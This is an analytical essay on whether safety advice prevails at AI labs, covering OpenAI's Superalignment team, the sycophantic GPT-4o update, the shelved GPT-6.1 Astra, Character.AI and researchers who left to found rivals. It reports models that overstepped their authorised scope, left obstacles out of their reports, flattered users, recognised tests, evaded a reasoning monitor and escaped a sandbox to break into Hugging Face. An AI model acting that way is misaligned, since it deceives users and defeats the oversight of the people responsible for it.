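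Bob McGrew, a research executive, told the team that OpenAI had declined its requests, according to Fortune's May article. Others took part in those decisions, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. In October, Fortune (2024) reported that she often had to settle arguments between safety-minded researchers and a more eager commercial team. A research team with a four-year goal can't easily compete for chips every three months against a product with customers waiting for it. OpenAI had presumably announced a fixed share to spare the team from that competition, although it could have defended quarterly budgets on the ground that every team should show what it will do with more chips before it gets them.

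Sutskever was probably one of the best-placed sponsors a safety team has had. In November 2023 he joined other directors in removing Altman as chief executive, but Altman returned within days. Goldman (2024) writes that Sutskever then seemed to disappear, and that many people wondered whether the company had pushed him out. His loss of influence probably weakened the team, as ethics teams elsewhere have suffered when a supportive executive left. But it can't be the whole explanation if the promise was as vague from the beginning as Fortune's source said.

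Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Goldman, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into the company's wider research. Leike moved to Anthropic, and Fortune (2024) named eight other researchers who had left OpenAI by August, including the co-founder John Schulman. Roughly half of OpenAI's safety staff had left by then.

Leike ended his resignation posts by urging OpenAI's employees to act with the seriousness their work demanded, and told them he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed. The company's leaders had publicly promised chips to the team he co-led, but the promise had no unit of measurement or timetable, and nobody outside management was responsible for checking it. The team therefore had little it could cite when the chips did not arrive.

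### A launch that made testers uneasy

OpenAI staff had just nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before it went into ChatGPT in May 2024, according to people who spoke to Fortune for an October article. The company has published much more about an update to the model a year later, because that update went wrong in a product used by several hundred million people.

The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could endanger users' mental health. In a short first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. The post does not mention any doubts about the update before the launch. OpenAI disclosed those in a longer account dated 2 May,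 *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The engineers had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of each user, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so the new reward probably increased sycophancy further.

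Before launching the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, which generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the update. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up answers, but it used those tests mainly to track progress over time. It had no launch test for sycophancy, even though people inside the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Other researchers there were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process, so it could not inform the decision.

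The warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers and does not say that any belonged to an alignment team. Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and a few were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Their role was only to inform the decision, and OpenAI does not mention any recommendation to delay.

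OpenAI says it had to choose whether to withhold the update because of testers' subjective impressions alone, despite good test results. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and it calls the launch "the wrong call". The company uses "we" throughout and doesn't name the people who made the decision or anyone who argued against it.

On the day the second post appeared, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user data overrule the vibe checks (Willison 2025). Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, is more sympathetic to the people who had to decide, because odd models are common, it is hard to work out what is wrong with one, and a lab may have hundreds of signals to check before a release. Relying on a feeling when nearly all of those signals look good also seems risky, and OpenAI might have launched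 few models if it had stopped every launch that seemed slightly off to someone.

This defence relies on favourable user data, which was poor evidence about sycophancy. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model should do well in a test of what users like. Suppose that one update in ten is sycophantic, and that user tests come out well for 90% of sycophantic updates and 70% of the others. A good result then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to 12.5%. Now suppose that testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of the others, regardless of the user results. If the testers also report unease, the chance rises to 30%. These figures are invented, but with any similar ones the testers' vague unease is stronger evidence about sycophancy than the users' approval.

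OpenAI's account presents only two options, launching the update or withholding it. A 30% chance of a fault might not justify cancelling an update, but it would justify asking the testers to spend three more days finding out what bothered them. A tester who senses a problem and asks for a few days to identify it is making a request that is easier to grant than a cancellation.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Staff watched users' reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's first post, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

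The testers' concerns had more effect on OpenAI's rules than on the launch. OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, and to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, run an early trial with volunteers. OpenAI did not say that testers could invoke the new rule themselves, so someone else still had to decide when an impression was worrying enough to block a launch.

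### A model that stayed in the lab

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, TheWrap). The company had planned to release the model in October, after beginning to release GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, on 3 September. GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to do more complicated work with less human help in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

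Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press that OpenAI made the decision because the model had fallen short in alignment tests. The first main problem was "scope authorization", meaning that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking the user's permission, or tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. The second was that it did not always report accurately what it had or had not done, and was more deceptive in this respect than its predecessor. The model in the invented tester's 14 logs, which claimed to have checked a spreadsheet, had the same kind of fault.

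Jain also described a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains. A persistent model gets more work done, but it is also more likely to look for unauthorised ways round obstacles. The product team could therefore have argued that some of the safety problem came from the improvement customers wanted.

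It is hard to say how bad the results were. Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not identify them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had set a demanding standard. OpenAI's safety overview for that model reported a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, another of the company's models. GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have reversed a recent improvement.

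Researchers raised the concerns, and Jain publicly backed the decision. OpenAI has not disclosed who formally recommended holding the model back, who approved that, or whether anyone argued for launching. Nothing published shows that the Safety Advisory Group was involved, though it would be the obvious channel for such a recommendation. It is also unclear whether anyone relied on the May 2025 rule, though the decision fits it well, since OpenAI blocked a launch because of deception, which it had earlier tested for mainly to track progress.

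### How much the Hugging Face incident explains

In July two OpenAI models escaped from the isolated environment where the company was testing them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI wrote in September that it had responded by pausing some frontier training for two weeks. It isolated its training systems better, expanded its monitoring, and strengthened its "alignment training and thresholds". It kept some larger training runs on hold until 28 August.

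The stricter thresholds are the most direct link between the incident and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI raised the standard in August, a model that would have passed in June could fail in September. The incident also made warnings that a model might exceed its authority easier to believe, because researchers could now cite something that had happened to the company two months earlier instead of relying on a forecast.

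OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that, five days earlier, an agent in training had found a way round its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it had better protections. It said the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, recalled that an experimental OpenAI model had also got into an Australian health database.

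OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the leading AI companies signed a letter in August on "pacing" AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were both dealing with a voluntary federal review whose details were not public. In September Altman endorsed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for slower development. Researchers and government officials were asking for stronger oversight, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Altman would have found it awkward to release, a few weeks later, a model that his own staff considered more deceptive than the last one.

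Still, the incident and the pressure alone can't explain the decision, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in early September, after the Hugging Face break-in and the letter. The main reported difference between the two models is that Astra did well enough in the company's alignment tests and the other model did not. The pressure did increase between the two decisions, which weakens the comparison. Most plausibly, the test results gave OpenAI a reason to stop, and the summer's events made its executives more willing to act on it.

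OpenAI also had less to lose from holding back GPT-6.1 Astra than the headlines suggested. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and stayed on sale. The company had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna a week earlier, and a spokesperson said that more models would follow soon. The timing was poor, because the announcement came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it likes to present new products. But the decision left a gap of only weeks in a crowded product line, whereas the Superalignment team had been asking for a fifth of the company's scarce computing power over four years.

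### What OpenAI released instead

On 27 October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported the release of a cheaper model from the 6.1 generation. OpenAI says Terra is more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, to stay within scope and to be honest about its limitations and what kept it from finishing a task. GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short in both respects, though OpenAI was comparing Terra with an older and weaker model.

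The replacement for the shelved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. OpenAI had planned the original release for October, so its customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a better Astra. The company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It was also raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and Anthropic was days away from its initial public offering.

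The new model still had some of the old one's faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a section headed "Blocker Deception", reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. For example, a model might tell the user that it had finished a report without mentioning that it had failed to open one of the sources. OpenAI was still looking for the cause when it released the models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

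OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it misreported its own work, but less than two months later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did worse than GPT-6 Astra on a form of the same problem. The two decisions may be consistent, since GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed by a wide margin and GPT-6.2 Astra by a narrow one, and GPT-6.1 Astra also exceeded its authority. Before OpenAI expanded its own use of GPT-6.2 Astra, it built Control Room, a system that monitors its models and can stop them. But it has not published comparable figures for the two models, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed, or whether the company relaxed that standard when a second cancellation would have done it more harm.

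In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card, the blogger thezvi says he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he thinks that similar scores on the alignment tests mean the company is losing ground. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. If that trend continues, safety researchers will find it harder to produce the kind of evidence that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, since a model that behaves well because it recognises a test gives them no misbehaviour to report.

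### Comparing the cases

| | Superalignment team's requests, 2023–24 | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence behind the advice | Forecasts about future AI | Testers' impressions, against good test results | Worse results than the predecessor in two safety evaluations |
| Timing | Years before the danger the team expected | Shortly before launch | Days or weeks before the planned launch |
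| Cost of following it | Up to a fifth of the computing power secured by mid-2023 | Delay to one of several routine updates | Delay to one model while its predecessor stayed on sale |
| Sponsor | Sutskever, until he lost his standing | None known | The head of safety systems, at least in public |
| Outside pressure | Little over computing power until the team had ended | Little until users complained | Strong, after several security incidents |
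| Result | Far less than promised, by anonymous accounts; team dissolved | Launch, then reversal within days | Release cancelled; replacement 50 days later |

Advice prevailed in the case where it was backed by measurements, required only a modest sacrifice, had an executive willing to defend it and coincided with strong outside pressure. Three cases are too few to show which of these factors mattered most, or whether all of them were necessary. The cases also differ in kind, since a request for chips affects the whole company's budget, while a warning about an update concerns one product.

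The comparison counts against some simple explanations. Access to the top of the company was not enough, because Sutskever was as senior as a safety team's sponsor is likely to be. Being easy to follow was not enough either, since OpenAI could have delayed the GPT-4o update for a few days with little disruption. Late advice can also succeed. The researchers who tested GPT-6.1 Astra objected close to the launch and prevailed, perhaps because they asked the company to wait rather than to rebuild the model within a week.

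In April 2025 the formal test results favoured launching and the people with doubts had only their own impressions, but in September 2026 the formal results supported the doubts. Somebody must have designed the 2026 tests and persuaded the company to take them seriously before anyone knew that GPT-6.1 Astra would fail them. That person may have influenced the decision more than anybody who spoke at the final meeting.

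### Why the public cases mislead

These cases became public for different reasons. People who knew the Superalignment team talked to reporters, and Leike announced why he was leaving. Users noticed that GPT-4o had started flattering them. GPT-6.1 Astra attracted attention because the company changed its mind close to the release, and the Wall Street Journal found out. Advice that leads to none of these events usually doesn't become public, whether or not executives follow it.

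Problems that labs fix quietly leave little record, and many cases where labs overrule safety advice stay hidden too. If a lab ignores a tester's warning but the fault harms only a few users, or harms them in a way they don't connect with the model, the public won't hear about the warning. OpenAI might have had no reason to publish its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update if the update had been a little less sycophantic.

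These omissions could distort the picture in either direction. Suppose a lab receives 100 serious safety recommendations in a year and follows 60 of them. If one in 20 of the accepted recommendations becomes public, and one in five of the rejected ones, outsiders will hear of three that were accepted and eight that were rejected. The lab will seem to follow 27% of the advice. If the lab is good at advertising its caution and its staff keep quiet, the proportions might be reversed. Outsiders would then hear of 12 accepted recommendations and two rejected ones, and the lab would seem to follow 86%.

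These three cases are known because former OpenAI employees have talked about the company and because it has published two unusually detailed accounts of its own bad decision. A company with more discreet staff and shorter post-mortems could have overruled its testers far more often and have nothing comparable on its record, so the cases don't show that OpenAI treats safety advice worse than its rivals do.

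Announced successes also need care, because a company chooses which reason to give. It could cancel a model that was slow, expensive or barely better than the last one and say it did so out of caution. This seems unlikely for GPT-6.1 Astra, since a company looking for a flattering excuse probably wouldn't say that its new model was more deceptive than its old one. But Jain's account comes from the company, and OpenAI has released neither the test results nor the recommendation that led to the decision.

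## What happens when researchers leave to build their own projects?

OpenAI's executives could keep GPT-6.1 Astra in the lab, but the people who built it could still resign. Researchers who disagree with a company's decision can take what they know to a rival or start their own company. Krakovna doubted that anyone could have complete binding power over a capabilities project, because the people who wanted to run it could in principle leave and set up their own organisation. If she is right, a veto would give safety researchers less control than it seems to, and executives also have less control than their formal power suggests.

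### A chatbot that Google would not release

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google, began building a chatbot as a side project. Noam Shazeer, a colleague who later joined him, told Business Insider (2023) that De Freitas recruited an "army" of helpers who neglected their own jobs to work on it. De Freitas apparently had no more authority over them than a safety researcher has over a product team. Shazeer was already well known for co-authoring the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other language models.

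According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, the two men asked Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot, tried to get it into the Google Assistant and later asked for a public demo. Executives turned them down repeatedly, at least once because the chatbot fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness. A former product manager on the project said Google refused even a limited release for the same reason. A Google spokesman said the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that a research prototype is far from a product people can safely use every day.

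Google also had commercial reasons for caution. Current and former employees said executives feared for the company's reputation and for its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. Shazeer thought large companies weigh the risk of a product that "can say anything" against what they might gain from it. A start-up has no search business to protect, so researchers who leave to found one have one less reason to be cautious.

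Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, personally asked the pair to stay and keep working on the chatbot, but he didn't promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated their company, Character Technologies, that November.

Google changed its position little more than a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the following February Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, which drew on technology the pair had worked on. Google said it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at the company, had told the group responsible for its AI principles that it might have to compromise to speed up releases, employees recalled in Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). She said products still had to score 100% on child safety, but 80 or 85% might be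 enough on fairness. OpenAI's launch probably influenced Google's change of position more than the two resignations did.

### What became of Character.AI

The new company's service, Character.AI, let people create and talk to chatbots with invented personalities. Dupré (2026) writes in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that investors valued the company at more than $1 billion by March 2023, though it had no revenue. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and bring back Shazeer, De Freitas and dozens of their colleagues. Shazeer, whom Google had not allowed to release a chatbot, became co-lead of Gemini.

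In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide seven months earlier after forming a deep attachment to Character.AI's chatbots. She alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards and did not respond adequately when he began to express thoughts of self-harm. Other families brought similar cases. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others on terms that were not immediately public (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, 2026). Google had previously said that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google had no role in designing or managing its models (Los Angeles Times, *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*, 2026). Because the defendants settled, no court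 ruled on whether the chatbots caused the harm in these cases.

Character.AI said in autumn 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Kentucky sued it in January 2026 and Pennsylvania in May. When the company filed for bankruptcy in October, its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In December the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), valued the winning bid for its app and brand at over $32 million. Of that, $24.7 million is cash, and the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million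 for a licence. Both sales still needed a judge's approval.

Google's reviewers may have reduced total harm by refusing, even if they moved the danger they saw to a company with weaker safeguards, because Google could have exposed far more people to the chatbot. More than 500 million people used the Google Assistant each month, against roughly 20 million for Character.AI at the height of its popularity. Nobody has measured how dangerous each release would have been per user. If Character.AI were ten times as dangerous per user, it would have done 40% as much total harm as a Google release to all those people, and if it were 50 times as dangerous, it would have done twice as much.

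### When refusing a project adds to the risk

In a simple model, an executive deciding whether to block a project would need to know the risk if it goes ahead in the lab (r), the chance that somebody rebuilds it elsewhere (q), and the risk if they do (s). Blocking the project removes r but adds q × s.

Suppose r is 1 and s is 2, so the project would be twice as dangerous elsewhere. If q is 0.6, blocking removes a risk of 1 and adds a risk of 1.2, so the total rises by 0.2. If q is 0.3, blocking adds only 0.6, and the total falls by 0.4. The two effects cancel out when q is 0.5. If the project would be no more dangerous elsewhere, blocking can't increase the risk, because q is never more than 1.

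The executive can also let the project go ahead with conditions. Suppose the conditions reduce the risk inside the lab from 1 to 0.7, but there is a 5% chance that the team finds them intolerable and rebuilds the project elsewhere, where the risk is 2. The expected risk is then 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 2, or about 0.77.

| Decision | Risk if q is 0.6 | Risk if q is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the project | 1.00 | 1.00 |
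| Allow it with conditions | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Block it | 1.20 | 0.60 |

With these figures, when a team is likely to rebuild the project elsewhere, an adviser who can only argue for conditions does more good than one who uses a veto. Otherwise, the veto does more good. Google might have kept De Freitas and Shazeer by granting their smallest request, access for outside researchers, with whatever safeguards it liked. But a small concession might only have encouraged them to ask for more.

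Strictly, q should include only rebuilding that happens because of the refusal. OpenAI would presumably have released ChatGPT whatever Google did with its own chatbot, so q should not include it. If a team needs three years to rebuild a project, other researchers may have found better safeguards by then, which would lower s. Character.AI, however, released its software in 2022, within about a year of its founding.

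An executive will also struggle to estimate q, because the people who know most about it want the project. They gain by exaggerating their readiness to leave, and he can't check what they say, as in Crawford and Sobel's model of biased advice. If he believes them every time, any researcher good enough to leave can overrule him.

The number of competitors also affects q. If nine other companies each have an independent 10% chance of taking up the project, the chance that at least one will is 61%. With three, it is 27%. Each company may therefore reasonably decide that refusing is pointless, even though all of them would be safer if they refused together. Anthropic's rule on marginal risk does a little to counter this reasoning.

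### Founders who left over safety

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, some of whom had worked on GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable model. Amodei has said the group believed that models would keep improving as developers gave them more computing power, but that this would not be enough by itself and developers also had to work on alignment. He has denied that they left because of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. His view is discouraging for advisers who try to persuade a frontier lab from the inside, because few of them have had as much say as he did.

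OpenAI hired Jan Leike in early 2021 and built up another alignment team, which later became part of the Superalignment effort. The company could recruit new safety researchers, but it was harder to replace people who had led its most important capabilities projects and also cared a great deal about safety. Such people could object to a training plan without anyone doubting that they understood it.

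Anthropic also gave OpenAI's remaining safety researchers somewhere to go, and Leike and John Schulman both moved there in 2024. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) observes that a major departure can lead to others. Managers may listen more carefully to an adviser who has a good offer from a rival. But if the most frustrated people keep accepting such offers, those who remain will have fewer allies.

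Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The founders said safe superintelligence would be the company's only goal and only product, and that its business model would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. Under that arrangement, Sutskever's old team would not have had to compete with products for chips every quarter. But the company still needs investors, who will presumably want a return eventually.

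### Did the new labs raise standards or speed up the race?

*Researchers United?*, a Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist, argues that start-ups of this kind show that other approaches are viable and put pressure on the companies their founders left. He has invested in AI for more than a decade, so he has professional reasons to welcome new companies, but some evidence supports his view. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its beta Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The order suggests imitation but doesn't prove it, because METR had been promoting such policies and the British government had asked companies to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023.

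Anthropic also gave critics a company to compare OpenAI with. It had trained a first version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 and held it back. In October 2023 Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI, co-wrote a research paper that compared this restraint favourably with OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told her that the paper had harmed the company. The comparison strengthened her argument but damaged her relations with him.

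Critics reply that Anthropic added another strong competitor to a race its founders considered dangerous. Holding Claude back did not prevent the release of ChatGPT, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. In a pitch to investors that year, which reached the press, it argued that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. It has since dropped its pledge to pause. Safe Superintelligence also announced at its founding that it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure safety stayed ahead.

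The displaced-risk calculation has to change for these cases. When Google blocked the chatbot and its builders left, a project at Character.AI replaced one at Google. OpenAI kept building after Amodei left, so Anthropic's models added to OpenAI's instead of replacing them. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a careful new lab creates half as much risk as each of four existing labs. To offset the risk it adds, it would have to reduce the risk at each of those labs by an eighth, on average.

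Anthropic may have led rival labs to adopt safety policies while also speeding up their work. Outsiders can read those policies, but they can't see how much more slowly the rivals would have moved without Anthropic. They also don't know whether Amodei could have restrained OpenAI by staying. There is therefore better evidence that new labs changed what companies publish about safety than that they reduced the danger.

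### Five days in November

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business, and investors, including Microsoft, had no vote on it. Four of the six directors (Sutskever, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) made the decision. They said Altman had not been consistently candid with them but gave the public no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day.

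The directors had the legal right to do all this. But on Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

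In the calculation, q had suddenly come close to 1. Microsoft had money, chips and rights to OpenAI's technology, so the employees could have resumed much the same work there with little delay. The non-profit would have kept its legal authority over a nearly empty company and had none over the new team. The letter claimed that the directors had told managers that destroying the company would be consistent with its mission. Whatever they meant, that could be true only if the work did not continue elsewhere.

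The employees had several reasons to sign. Many were loyal to Altman, and the board had not explained itself. They were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. Some later told reporters that they had not really wanted to work for Microsoft. But the directors could not have found out how many were bluffing without risking the company.

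The Brookings commentary presents the revolt as evidence that skilled staff have unusual power, and expresses the hope that they will use it to make AI safer. In this case they used it to restore a chief executive over the objections of the board, the only people who could dismiss him. The board also depends on the staff, which matters to a safety adviser who is counting on the board.

The episode is an imperfect test, though, of whether a board can stop a dangerous project. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors might have kept more of the staff on their side if they had blocked a particular model and published their evidence.

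### What makes rebuilding more or less likely

Departing researchers need an enormous amount of computing power, and company leaders control the budgets that pay for it, as the Brookings commentary points out. Start-ups have less computing power, data and money than the large companies, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI adds Google Gemini co-lead as competition for AI talent intensifies*. Character.AI's founders went back to Google after three years, and Nvidia has hired the team behind Essential AI, a start-up whose researchers included another of the Transformer's inventors. Sutskever partly disagrees, and argued in November 2025 that his company had more computing power for research than its size suggested because larger rivals use so much of theirs to serve customers.

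High costs make a new company less likely, but a researcher can move to a rival that already has the chips. In June 2026 Shazeer left Google again, this time for OpenAI, less than two years after his expensive return. Two days after he announced it, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Neither is known to have left because Google refused him a project. A project rebuilt at one of these companies would fall under a published safety framework, so s might be lower than at a start-up. But the rival could also build a much more powerful version, which would raise s.

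Investors have funded famous founders generously. By April 2025 they valued Safe Superintelligence at about $32 billion, although it had released no product. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion that summer. Despite this funding, both companies lost team members. Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in 2025, and Barret Zoph left Thinking Machines in January 2026, returned to OpenAI and was leaving it again by June.

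Most employees of a frontier lab could not attract sums close to these. The Brookings commentary cites an experienced technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has since grown, but companies still pay standout researchers $5 million a year or more. According to Axios, the most sought-after people offer more than the knowledge in papers and code. They can judge which ideas are worth pursuing, have run enormous experiments and can recruit other scientists. An executive who refuses a project therefore runs a considerable risk that it will reappear elsewhere if it is Shazeer's, but little risk if it comes from an ordinary team.

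Non-compete clauses can also limit how soon people can rebuild, because they forbid employees to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. English courts will enforce a clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. According to press reports in April 2025, Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to clauses of up to a year, and paid them while they waited. The British government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but did not enact it. In November 2025 it asked for views on a wider set of options, including a cap on length and a complete ban.

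California has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses since the nineteenth century. Since 2024, its law has also declared them void wherever the employee signed them, though a British court might not agree. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a researcher there can resign and join a rival within days. She may use her general skill and experience in the new job, but not trade secrets such as code or model weights.

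A one-year noncompete clause more often delays rebuilding a project than prevents it. But the field moves so fast that within a year the project may lose its value, or the lab may find a safer way to do it. Such a clause would also have made the threat by 700 OpenAI employees to join Microsoft much weaker, because they would have had little leverage over the board if they couldn't start until late 2024.

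But the same clause binds people who leave because they think their employer is careless. Under a one-year restriction, Amodei and his colleagues could not have started work at Anthropic until the end of 2021, and Leike could not have gone there in the month he resigned. A safety researcher in London who resigns after losing an important argument may therefore face a year without work in her field, so her managers have less reason to fear losing her.

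## Does a safety researcher achieve more by staying, speaking out or quitting?

A safety researcher who loses an argument at a frontier lab can accept the decision, keep arguing or resign. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this kind of choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He called leaving an organisation "exit" and trying to change it from within "voice", and examined when one helps or hinders the other.

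One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which lost long-distance peanut traffic to lorries and did not improve. Competition put little pressure on its managers because they could count on public money to cover the losses. Lorries also made it easy to leave, so the railway first lost the customers who cared most about good service and would have complained loudest if they had been stuck with the trains.

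Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, where about 14 of roughly 30 AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune that the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". If, hypothetically, 12 of the 30 would have objected openly to a reckless launch, and 10 of those 12 were among those who left, the share of objectors would have fallen from 40% to about 13% without executives silencing anyone.

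But Hirschman also thought that the possibility of exit strengthens voice, because a manager listens more carefully to an employee he might lose. The threat works only if the manager believes it and the employee hasn't left yet. Voice therefore works best when leaving is possible but not too easy. Loyalty helps because loyal employees argue before they leave, and give a manager more reason to worry when they talk of leaving.

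A researcher who thinks her employer may build something that endangers everyone is still in danger after she resigns, unlike a restaurant customer, who can avoid bad food by eating elsewhere. Hirschman expected people in her position to stay too long, telling themselves that the organisation would be even worse without them. He had in mind American officials who privately doubted the Vietnam War. One of them, George Ball, became the government's devil's advocate. His colleagues could hear him out, feel that they had considered the other side, and carry on with the war.

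### Ten people in a careless company

In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a case for staying. He imagined a company in a great hurry that pays lip service to AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously, although ten of its employees do. He worried that safety researchers were planning mainly for a responsible developer with a comfortable lead, when many companies might have no more political will than the one he imagined.

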